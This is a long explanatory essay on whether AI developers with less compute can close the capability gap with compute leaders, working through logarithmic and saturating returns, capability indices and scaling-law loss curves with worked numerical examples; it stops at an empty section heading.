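# Saturating returns and capability ceilings: when AI followers catch up with compute leaders

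## What does it mean for an AI follower to catch up?

AI developers train a model by using software to adjust billions of its internal numbers until it predicts text accurately or solves practice problems. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model or to run it afterwards. Over the past decade, more compute has fairly reliably meant a better model.

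Developers have very unequal amounts of compute. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than its Chinese competitors Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Here, the leader is the developer with the most compute, and a follower is any developer with less. The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's.

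Followers often improve quickly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that makers of cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have often matched expensive proprietary models in less than a year. But the leader improves too, so a follower whose new model equals the leader's model from last year has not yet caught up. If the remaining gap shrinks, governments that want to regulate a capability may need a great many developers to comply, while if it persists, the strongest systems stay with a few wealthy firms.

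### Compute, chips and algorithms

Hardware price-performance is the amount of computing a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimated it by dividing the peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From 2023 to the end of 2025, it rose by about 49% a year after inflation, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. But it barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to account for most new spending.

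Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image-recognition system, by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 43. Cheaper chips multiply the savings from better algorithms. The cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

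Estimates for language models are much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. It also attributes much of the gain to better training data, so "algorithmic" is a loose label for everything that isn't hardware.

Effective compute puts the two quantities together: compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer who spends 10^25 operations with methods four times as efficient as some baseline has 4 × 10^25 operations of effective compute, since the baseline methods would have needed that many to do as well. (Fogelson and colleagues fold hardware gains into the same term, because they start from a budget in dollars. When one counts operations, cheaper chips already show up in the compute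 itself.)

When the leader and the follower both adopt a new method that helps equally at every scale, the ratio of their effective compute doesn't change. Suppose the leader has 10^26 operations and the follower has 10^25, and the method makes every operation worth ten of the old ones. They now have 10^27 and 10^26 operations of effective compute, and the ratio is still ten. But the assumption that a method helps equally at every scale may not hold. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If gains like that continue at larger scales, the leader benefits more from the same method and the ratio widens. The experiments stopped many orders of magnitude short of a modern training run, though, so an equal multiplier is a reasonable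 starting assumption.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues built a small model of what shared progress does to unequal developers. Money buys compute, and compute yields performance. Write H for the function that turns an investment i into operations, and A for the function that turns operations into performance p. Then

p = A(H(i)).

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a model's error rate on its training task. Pilz and colleagues reserve "capability" for the ability to solve real-world problems, which may emerge more abruptly. Over time, H improves as chips get cheaper, and A improves as algorithms get better. These improvements shift the whole curve of performance against investment, with two consequences.

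Progress has an access effect, which makes a given level of performance cheaper, and a performance effect, which lets a given budget buy more performance. If progress cuts training costs tenfold, a model that used to cost $100 million to train now costs $10 million, and a follower with $10 million can build it. But a leader who still has $100 million can now build a model that would previously have cost $1 billion, so the follower reaches the leader's old level of performance just as the leader moves beyond it.

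Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of actor (a large compute investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual) and a performance threshold that unlocks a hypothetical Capability X. At first nobody can reach the threshold. One round of progress takes the large investor past it, a second takes the company past it, and a third the individual. By then the large investor is well beyond the threshold and working on things nobody else can do, so capabilities can spread without the leader necessarily losing any advantage.

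The scenario rests on simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues later relax: each actor's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from efficiency improvements, and actors can use only the models they train themselves. The leaders' spending is plainly not constant. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If a follower had a flat budget and gained only from chips getting cheaper at the recent 49% a year, the ratio of the leaders' training compute to its own would more than triple annually. The third assumption fails when a developer publishes a model's weights, because people who could never have paid for the training can then use the model.

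In this model, if developers use the same algorithms and more compute never lowers performance, the developer with more compute is never behind, but its lead can shrink or grow as algorithms improve. If better algorithms make every operation worth k of the old ones, a level of performance that used to take b operations now takes b/k. This holds whatever the shape of A, so the access effect is the same factor for everyone. The performance effect, A(k × b) − A(b), depends on how steeply the curve climbs from b to k × b. On a logarithmic compute axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, leader and follower both move right by the same distance, but along different stretches of the curve. If the leader's stretch is flatter, the follower gains more from the same progress and the gap narrows. The gap stays the same if the two stretches are equally steep, and grows if the leader's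 is steeper.

Pilz and colleagues see this, and attach a condition to their conclusion: large investors keep their performance advantage absent a ceiling, whether the limit is technical or a point past which better performance is no longer useful. (They add that in zero-sum competition even a marginal lead can be worth a lot.)

They also credit the idea to Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), whose *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* introduced both effects for training data instead of compute. Tucker et al. wanted to test the intuition that firms with little data would catch up with data-rich firms if machine learning needed less data. They judged it only partially correct, for much the same reason: the data-rich firms' systems improve as well. Their model assumes only that more data always helps and that, past some point, each extra piece helps less.

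Tucker and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of efficiency improvement that affect a follower differently. An improvement can act like multiplying every firm's data, or like adding the same fixed amount to each firm's data, as when all firms can use the same outside dataset. Suppose one firm has 1,000 examples and another has 100. Multiplying both by ten leaves the ratio at ten, but adding the equivalent of 1,000 examples to each gives them 2,000 and 1,100, a ratio below two. Effective compute, as usually defined, is multiplicative, so a fixed compute ratio is the natural case to study.

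### Odds, log-odds and ability

So far the vertical axis, "performance", has had no units, but we need to choose a unit to tell whether a gap has narrowed. The usual unit is the percentage of tasks a model gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, but this score can't go above 100%.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), and have no upper limit. Tucker and colleagues interpret them as the number of successes to expect before the first error when a model attempts a task repeatedly. That number is 99 at 99% reliability and 999 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point raises the odds about tenfold.

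The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a success rate of 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, about 4.6 at 99% and about 6.9 at 99.9%. Every tenfold rise in the odds adds about 2.3, even when the success rate is already near 100%.

Log-odds are the working unit of item response theory, a family of statistical models that came out of the psychological testing of humans and that, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, now underlies much of the testing of AI. The theory gives every test-taker an ability and every task a difficulty, on one common scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of success is a logistic function of the difference:

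chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%; well above, it flattens out near 100%, and well below, near zero. Rearranged, the formula is simpler still:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty.

If a leader and a follower attempt the same task, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the task's difficulty, so the difference between their log-odds equals the difference between their abilities. If the leader is one unit more able, its odds are 2.7 times the follower's on every task, easy or hard.

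Ability in this sense is a latent quantity, which statisticians infer from test results because they can't observe it directly. Enough tests of differing difficulty give an unbounded scale, because a harder test can always measure a stronger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Standard item response theory uses results on individual questions. Ho and colleagues lacked these for many benchmarks, so they treated each benchmark as a single item and modelled its average score as a logistic function of capability minus difficulty, with a separate steepness for each benchmark. The same method produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks.

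Ho and colleagues summarize each model's ability in a single number, which can't capture its strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one about locating images. The scale's unit and zero point are conventions, because the fit is equally good after adding a constant to every ability and difficulty, or after stretching both and reducing the steepness to match. Neither change could turn a growing gap into a shrinking one, but stretching some parts of the scale more than others could. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which fits abilities in a similar way, describes the choice of scale for a latent factor as arbitrary.

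### Score gap, distance and lag

There are three common ways to state how far a follower is behind the leader. The score gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's results on a bounded test, in percentage points. The distance on a latent capability scale is the difference between their abilities. The lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level.

A made-up case shows how far they can disagree. The follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, one year later. The leader's ability starts at 0 in year 0 and rises by one unit a year until year 2, then by two units a year. Both developers take a test of difficulty 0.

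| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's ability | 1 | 6 |
| Follower's ability | 0 | 4 |
| Leader's score | 73% | 99.8% |
| Follower's score | 50% | 98.2% |
| Score gap | 23 points | 1.6 points |
| Distance in ability | 1 unit | 2 units |
| Lag | 12 months | 12 months |

Between year 1 and year 4, the score gap nearly disappears, the distance doubles and the lag stays the same. All three figures are correct, so someone could report that the follower is catching up, falling back or holding steady, depending on which measure they chose.

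The size of the gap between real models also depends on the measure. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting scored 8.7 ECI points above the Chinese model Kimi K2. It led by 49 percentage points on a mock version of a high-school mathematics competition, but by only 15 on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems on which both models did badly.

How many months a follower lags depends on how fast the leader is improving. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A follower 7 points back is six months behind at the faster pace and fourteen months behind at the slower one. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since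 January by an average of four months, or 8 points. Gaining 8 points would take about seven months at 14 points a year, so the leaders had evidently gained them faster than their average pace.

None of these measures determines in advance how more compute will change the gap. Fogelson and colleagues show that whether the gap eventually closes depends on how the chosen measure responds to compute. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only to illustrate the two effects and made no claim about the slopes. Tucker and colleagues surveyed experiments on data and found that most researchers fit a power law and at least one group fit a logarithm.

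## Why does a fixed compute ratio keep a constant gap under logarithmic returns?

Returns are logarithmic when multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 operations then adds as much as going from 10^25 to 10^26, although the second step takes ten times as many extra operations. A leader who stays ten times ahead of a follower therefore keeps the same capability lead as both scale up. Each further operation adds less capability, which by itself would narrow the gap, but the difference in their number of operations also grows, and the two effects cancel exactly.

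### Deriving the gap and the lag

Write a developer's capability as

capability = a + b log C,

where C is its effective compute, a fixes the zero point of the scale, and b is the slope, meaning how much capability a given multiplication of compute buys. If the follower has C and the leader has r times as much, the difference between them is

(a + b log rC) − (a + b log C) = b log r,

because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The follower's compute drops out, so the gap is the same at 10^20 operations as at 10^30. A better algorithm that multiplies both sides' effective compute by g gives each of them an extra b log g, which cancels too.

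Only a logarithmic curve keeps the gap constant for every fixed compute ratio. Suppose that for some performance curve P, the difference P(rC) − P(C) depends on the ratio r but not on compute C. Differentiating with respect to r and then setting r to 1 shows that C × P′(C) is a constant, b. The curve's slope is therefore b/C, so P(C) is b log C plus a constant, using natural logarithms. We can then test whether a fixed compute ratio keeps a constant gap by checking whether capability is a straight line when plotted against log compute.

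The lag takes a separate calculation. The leader stood where the follower stands now when the leader's effective compute was 1/r of what it is today. If that compute grows by a factor g each year, the lag in years is

lag = log r / log g.

The slope b doesn't appear in the lag, and the growth rate g doesn't appear in the gap.

If r = 10 and both sides' effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the lag is log 10 / log 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. Twelvefold is a cautious figure for a leading developer. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At recent rates, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, and a yearly doubling of algorithmic efficiency is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Multiplying these three factors gives twelve.

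The table compares this case with three others. In each, the leader starts with ten times the follower's compute, two years pass, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on an imaginary scale. The leader's growth rate was the same before the two years began.

| Leader's yearly growth | Follower's yearly growth | Compute ratio after two years | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12× | 12× | 10 | 10 points | 11 months |
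| 3× | 3× | 10 | 10 points | 25 months |
| 12× | 6× | 40 | 16 points | 18 months |
| 12× | 24× | 2.5 | 4 points | 4 months |

In the second row, progress has slowed for everyone. The follower is now more than two years behind instead of one, but the capability gap is the same.

In the third row the ratio doubles every year, and each doubling adds another 3 points to the gap. Fogelson and colleagues study a harsher version, in which the leader's spending grows exponentially while the follower's stays flat. On a logarithmic scale, the gap widens by the same amount every year, without limit. The follower gains only in the fourth row, where its effective compute grows faster than the leader's. Some of that faster growth could come from better algorithms, but only ones the leader doesn't have.

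Epoch AI applies this reasoning about compute ratios to American and Chinese developers. Its weak guess is that the overall compute gap between them hasn't changed much, which has kept the capability gap roughly steady. The guess is weak because the data cover only training compute, not whole compute budgets, and the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

### A capability scale built without compute data

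A benchmark score can't show whether capability is linear in log compute, because the score can't exceed 100%. To account for this limit, David Owen (2024) fitted S-shaped logistic curves to scores on two large collections of tasks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, as a function of log compute. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) converted scores to log-odds, extracted the main component shared by the benchmarks, and found that it correlated with log compute. The two results are nearly equivalent, because if a score follows a logistic curve in log compute, its log-odds follow a straight line.

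Fogelson and colleagues give a reason to expect logarithmic returns. In scaling experiments, reducible loss, the part of a model's prediction error that more effective compute can remove, falls as a power of compute: loss = A × C^−α. Taking logarithms gives −log loss = α log C − log A, which is a straight line in log C, although the loss itself flattens toward a floor. If ability tracks the logarithm of the loss, it should also be linear in log compute.

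The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a broader check. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who ran a least-squares fit to find the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and steepnesses that bring predicted scores closest to actual ones. The fit can place two benchmarks on one scale when the same models were tested on both. If those models score 90% on one and 20% on the other, the second is harder. Because the fit depends on this overlap, Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. To fix the scale's arbitrary zero and unit, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

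The fit used neither training compute nor release dates, so it did not force ability to rise linearly with log compute. When Ho and colleagues plotted ability against log compute, the relationship appeared linear.

They then measured the slope within families of models that share a training recipe, so that better algorithms in later models wouldn't inflate it. Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families gave 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 units of ability per unit of natural log compute, an average of 0.168. Pooling every model with a compute estimate gave 0.22, but that figure also reflects algorithmic progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

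These slopes give a rough size for the gap in ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' fit and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 points. At the average slope, ten times the compute adds about 9 ECI points, with a range of 7 to 11 across the three families.

Ho and colleagues attribute the progress that compute doesn't explain to algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, but estimates vary widely across families, and the full range is from 1 to 50. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so a sixfold gain makes effective compute grow thirtyfold a year, and the lag at a compute ratio of ten shrinks to eight months. At that rate, the average slope predicts about 0.57 units of progress a year, close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues observed at the frontier.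 This match doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because they obtained the sixfold figure by subtracting compute's contribution from the same ability scores.

### Separating compute from know-how

A compute ratio determines the gap only if both developers turn compute into capability equally well. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how far this is true. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) times the number of text fragments it trained on. Then they fitted

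log-odds of score = constant + β log C + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The period effect captures progress shared by everyone, the developer effect captures what a firm does better than others across its models, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. The estimated slope β is 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute, so a leader with ten times the compute and equal methods would have 2.2 times the odds of a right answer. After correcting for guesses, the leader would score 69% on an exam where the follower scores 50%.

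The other effects can be expressed as multiples of compute. Models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first with the same compute and the same developer. A tenfold increase in compute raises log-odds by 0.79, so this difference has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. By the same conversion, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within one firm, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

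If the leader has r times the follower's compute but the follower is s times as efficient, the gap is b log(r/s), where b is the score gained per unit of log compute. The gap vanishes when s reaches r. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores, so a tenfold compute ratio does little to predict which of two randomly picked models scores higher.

Compute mattered far more at the frontier. From Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of the last, training compute rose about 5,000-fold and the log-odds rose by 2.5. At 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, the predicted rise is 2.9, which is more than the actual rise. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the leading model's performance to compute in the first period and 88% in the last.

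I'm wary of the exact shares. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, since OpenAI hasn't published it. When Mertens and colleagues excluded models with estimates like this, compute remained the largest contributor, but the improvement they credited to it fell from 2.9 to 1.5.

The slope may also be too steep for the largest models. When Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at their median compute, they found a slope of 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. At a slope of 0.47, the predicted rise from the 5,000-fold increase is only 1.7. A fixed tenfold ratio would multiply the odds by 3 among small models but only by 1.6 among large ones, so the gap would shrink as both developers increased their compute.

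This is the most direct evidence in the study against strictly logarithmic returns, but there are other possible explanations. Each half has only 61 models, and random errors in the compute figures, which are likely worse for big proprietary models, flatten a measured slope even when the true one is steep. A separate test also found no fall in the slope over time. It was 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third, and the differences were not statistically significant. The study also leaves out reasoning models, so it provides no evidence about the methods that have led progress since.

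### The current pace of the frontier

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ECI scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on release, from o1-mini (136.6, September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5, June 2026). Its slope is the 14 points a year mentioned earlier. Extended to 12 November 2026, the line reaches 168.0, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model.

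Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later Epoch AI's newsletter gave its score as 174, which is above trend but just inside the interval. Some of the excess may come from changes in the scale, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which changes old scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in the data used for the trend line, but 152 on Epoch AI's page for the model, *Claude Opus 4.5*. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 in the November newsletter.

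By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering. A record ECI score also doesn't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the ECI on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard for an employee.

### Does a straight line over time show logarithmic returns?

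Steady progress of 14 points a year is consistent with logarithmic returns and exponentially growing compute, but it doesn't establish that returns are logarithmic. The annual gain is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in effective compute, multiplied by the number of tenfold increases per year, and a plot of progress against time shows only the product. A slope of 9 points per tenfold increase gives 14 points a year if effective compute grows about 36-fold annually. A slope of 4.5 points gives the same annual gain if effective compute grows about 1,300-fold. Returns to compute could therefore have been flattening for two years while faster algorithmic progress made up the difference.

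In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 around April 2024. Training compute grew roughly fivefold a year both before and after, so it can't account for the near-doubling. The change coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

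The acceleration could be partly an artefact. Ho and colleagues, who found a similar break, tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it still detected acceleration 38% of the time. A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that people design benchmarks in response to current models, so a change in what they test could look like a change in the models.

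New methods that help everyone equally leave the gap unchanged, but a method that changes the slope also changes the gap. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility but had too little data to test it. If a new training recipe raised the slope from 0.12 to 0.20, the range across the families in their data, a tenfold compute lead would go from 7 ECI points to 11 with no added compute. The closest available test is the three period slopes in Mertens and colleagues' data, which are compatible with no change or a modest rise.

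The index also depends on the curve used to fit it. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve for simplicity, but they also tried a clipped line, in which a score rises in direct proportion to ability until it hits 0 or 100%. The clipped line fitted just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4% for the logistic curve, but it spaces models differently. On the logistic curve, going from 90% to 99% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 92%. On the clipped line, the first gain takes only about a fifth as much extra ability as the second. An index that rises in a straight line with log compute under one assumption could therefore bend under the other, and the benchmark data give no clear reason to prefer either.

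Overlap between tests limits the problem, because a model that scores near the top of one benchmark usually scores in the middle of a harder one. But overlap helps least at the frontier, where the spacing of the scale is least certain. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most results sit on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

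The cleanest evidence would come from models that share a recipe and differ only in compute, over a wide range. Ho and colleagues had only four models in each family, too few to tell a straight line from a slight curve. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. If all three trained on about the same amount of text, their compute is proportional to their size, and the slope falls from 11 points per tenfold increase in compute between the first two to under 5 between the last two. That looks like flattening returns, but the 90% interval for the smallest model runs from 104 to 121, and if its true score is near the top of that range, the three points lie on a straight line.

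## How does a ceiling let followers catch up?

Returns to compute saturate when each doubling of compute adds less capability than the last and the total gain approaches a limit, the ceiling. A leader close to the ceiling has almost nothing left to gain, while a follower further below it still has room to improve. The capability gap between them can therefore close even if the leader keeps its whole advantage in compute.

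### Test scores at a constant compute ratio

Suppose the log-odds of success on a test rise linearly with log compute, so the score follows a logistic curve. The leader always has ten times the follower's compute, which makes its log-odds 2 units higher. (This is a steep curve. Mertens and colleagues estimated 0.79 units for MMLU-Pro.) Both developers then multiply their compute by the same factor.

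| Compute of both, relative to the start | Log-odds, follower and leader | Follower's score | Leader's score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | −1 and 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 100× | 3 and 5 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 4 points |
| 3,200× | 6 and 8 | 99.75% | 99.97% | 0.2 points |

The distance in log-odds is 2 units in every row. But near 100%, the score gap is the difference between two small failure rates. Every tenfold increase in both developers' compute divides each failure rate by about 7, so it divides the gap by about 7 too.

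The gap is also small at the bottom of the curve. With a hundredth of the compute in the first row, the developers would score 0.7% and 4.7%. The gap is widest when one score is as far below 50% as the other is above it, so on a hard test followers fall further behind before they catch up.

Real scores have roughly this shape. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for thousands of open-weight models on six tests. For each test, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) An S-shaped curve in log compute fitted these top scores about as well as a much more flexible curve and predicted later models' scores slightly better. The S-shaped curve allows for a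 ceiling below 100%.

### Training loss at a constant compute ratio

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Lower loss is better, so a ceiling on performance is a floor on the loss. Even a perfect model couldn't reach zero loss, because the first half of a sentence doesn't determine the rest.

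The 2022 Chinchilla study fitted loss to a model's size and the amount of text it trained on. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the exponent this implies for a developer who splits compute between the two in the best way. With the other constants filled in, the curve is

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7,

where C is the number of operations. The 1.7 is the floor, and the first term is the reducible loss.

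A leader with 10^24 operations then has a loss of 1.904, and a follower with 10^23 has 1.991, a gap of 0.087. If both get a thousand times more compute, their losses fall to 1.770 and 1.800, and the gap shrinks to 0.030. On a geometric average, the leader gives the correct token about 9% more probability than the follower does before the increase, and about 3% more after it.

The follower's reducible loss is 10^0.155 = 1.43 times the leader's at any scale, so the gap is always 43% of the leader's reducible loss and vanishes only as that loss does. Each tenfold increase in both developers' compute removes 30% of the gap, so halving it takes almost a 90-fold increase. Pearce and Song also list constants from a re-analysis of the Chinchilla data, with an exponent of 0.178 and a floor of 1.82. With those constants, the gap in the example shrinks slightly faster, from 0.072 to 0.021.

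### A follower whose budget never grows

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, study a harder case for the follower, in which the compute ratio grows every year. Both developers spend $1,000 on training in the first year. The follower, which trains the "meek" model, keeps spending $1,000 a year, while the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year.

They assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year and that better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Both developers benefit equally. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year, and the leader's grows 3.92 × 3.57 = 14-fold. If g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment, and C₀ is the compute both start with, the gap in loss after t years is

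gap = A[(g_h g_a)^t C₀]^−α − A[(g_h g_a g_i)^t C₀]^−α.

Here A is 1070 and α is 0.155. The floor is the same for both developers, so it cancels. At their figure of 10^17 operations per dollar, C₀ is 10^20, which gives these values:

| Year | Leader's yearly spending | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
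| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.423 | 0.220 | 0.202 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.239 | 0.073 | 0.166 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The gap rises and then falls because each developer removes a fixed percentage of its own remaining reducible loss each year. The leader removes 34% and the follower 19%. Both start with the same reducible loss, so the leader improves more in the first year (0.285 against 0.162) and pulls ahead. By year 10 the leader has only 0.014 left, and 34% of that is about 0.005. The follower still has 0.102 left, and 19% of that is about 0.02, so it improves four times as much per year as the leader.

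The gap peaks when both improve at the same speed. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives

t = ln[ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a)] / (α ln g_i) = ln(2.64 / 1.37) / (0.155 × 1.27) ≈ 3.3 years.

Gundlach and colleagues call this peak the inflection point, although it is the maximum. A and C₀ drop out of the formula for its date, so a larger starting budget lowers the peak without changing when it occurs. Time is measured from when the follower's budget was last enough to train a leading model. For a $1,000 budget, they put that date at 2017, so the peak would have come around 2020. For OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, they put the peak in the early to mid 2020s.

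After its peak, the gap closes slowly. In year 10 it is still 44% of its maximum, and from then on it halves about every three and a half years. Meanwhile, the follower keeps falling further behind in time. In year 10 it is at the level the leader reached 4.8 years earlier.

In the last row of the table, the leader also has to spend $200 billion on one model. Five years later it would be spending about $110 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy. If the leader runs out of money and its spending stops growing after year 5, the follower gets closer, with a gap in year 10 of 0.064 instead of 0.088. Gundlach and colleagues also tried slower and halted growth, and concluded that it makes little difference because the leader is gaining so little from extra compute by then.

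### How firm is the date of the peak?

An older scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found a much smaller exponent, 0.057. With that exponent, the formula gives a peak at nine years, which Gundlach and colleagues round to about ten.

I would give the longer figure little weight, because Pearce and Song show that the smaller exponent is largely an artefact. Kaplan and colleagues used small models, left out some of the models' parameters when counting compute, and fitted a curve with no floor. The missing floor alone can flatten the slope substantially. At 10^20 operations, the Chinchilla curve has a total loss of 2.55, of which only 0.85 is reducible. Measuring the slope there without subtracting the floor would give an exponent of 0.155 × 0.85 / 2.55 = 0.05. According to a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies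 that fit no floor report an exponent of about 0.05.

Other changes make the peak come earlier. With the re-analysed exponent of 0.178, it comes at 2.9 years. With an exponent of 0.155 and the Epoch AI growth rates mentioned earlier (tenfold for algorithms, 1.49-fold for hardware), it comes at about two years if training compute still grows fivefold. Faster shared progress helps the follower here because both developers reach the flat part of the curve sooner.

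All of these dates assume that the follower gets every improvement at once. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, the follower's yearly growth factor is lower and the peak comes later.

### From loss to test scores

People use models for their capabilities, so the argument needs a link between capabilities and loss. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that most capabilities improve steadily as loss falls, though some may jump abruptly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) offers some support, reporting that models that reach the same loss on the same corpus have similar capabilities, even when they differ in size or design. This holds only while the mix of training data stays fixed, and the relationship between loss and performance on a particular task can be irregular.

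Gundlach and colleagues translated loss into scores by fitting an S-shaped curve to results on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. They inferred each model's loss from its size and training data instead of measuring it. On this curve, the score gap between the leader and the meek model starts small, grows and then closes, as in the logistic example.

They also considered tasks in which several steps all have to go right. If a model gets one step right with probability s, it completes p steps with probability s^p. The more steps a task has, the longer the leader's advantage lasts. In the second row of the logistic example, the follower succeeds on 95.3% of single steps and the leader on 99.3%. On a five-step task, their success rates are 78% and 97%, so the gap grows from 4 points to 18. Near the ceiling, the gap on a p-step task is about p times the gap on a single step.

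Gundlach and colleagues also found that the largest gap is smaller for longer tasks, but this is because no model in their sample scored above 80%. Their fitted curve levels off there, so even a model at the ceiling would complete only 0.8^5 = 33% of five-step tasks. They acknowledge that a higher ceiling would change the result. In the logistic example, where the ceiling is 100%, the largest gap is 46 points for one step and 59 points for five. A long task can therefore give the leader a larger and longer-lasting advantage.

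Because a test with a maximum score forces convergence, Gundlach and colleagues add a measure that has no maximum. It is the number of tokens of human text an ideal observer must read to decide which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The observer knows the probability each model gave to every token, and needs about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. In the flat-budget example, that is 13 tokens at the peak, 30 in year 10 and 79 in year 15. The models become harder to tell apart, but a short paragraph is still enough in year 15. A human judge would need more text, and Gundlach and colleagues include a slowdown factor for this.

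### Running a model on a fixed budget

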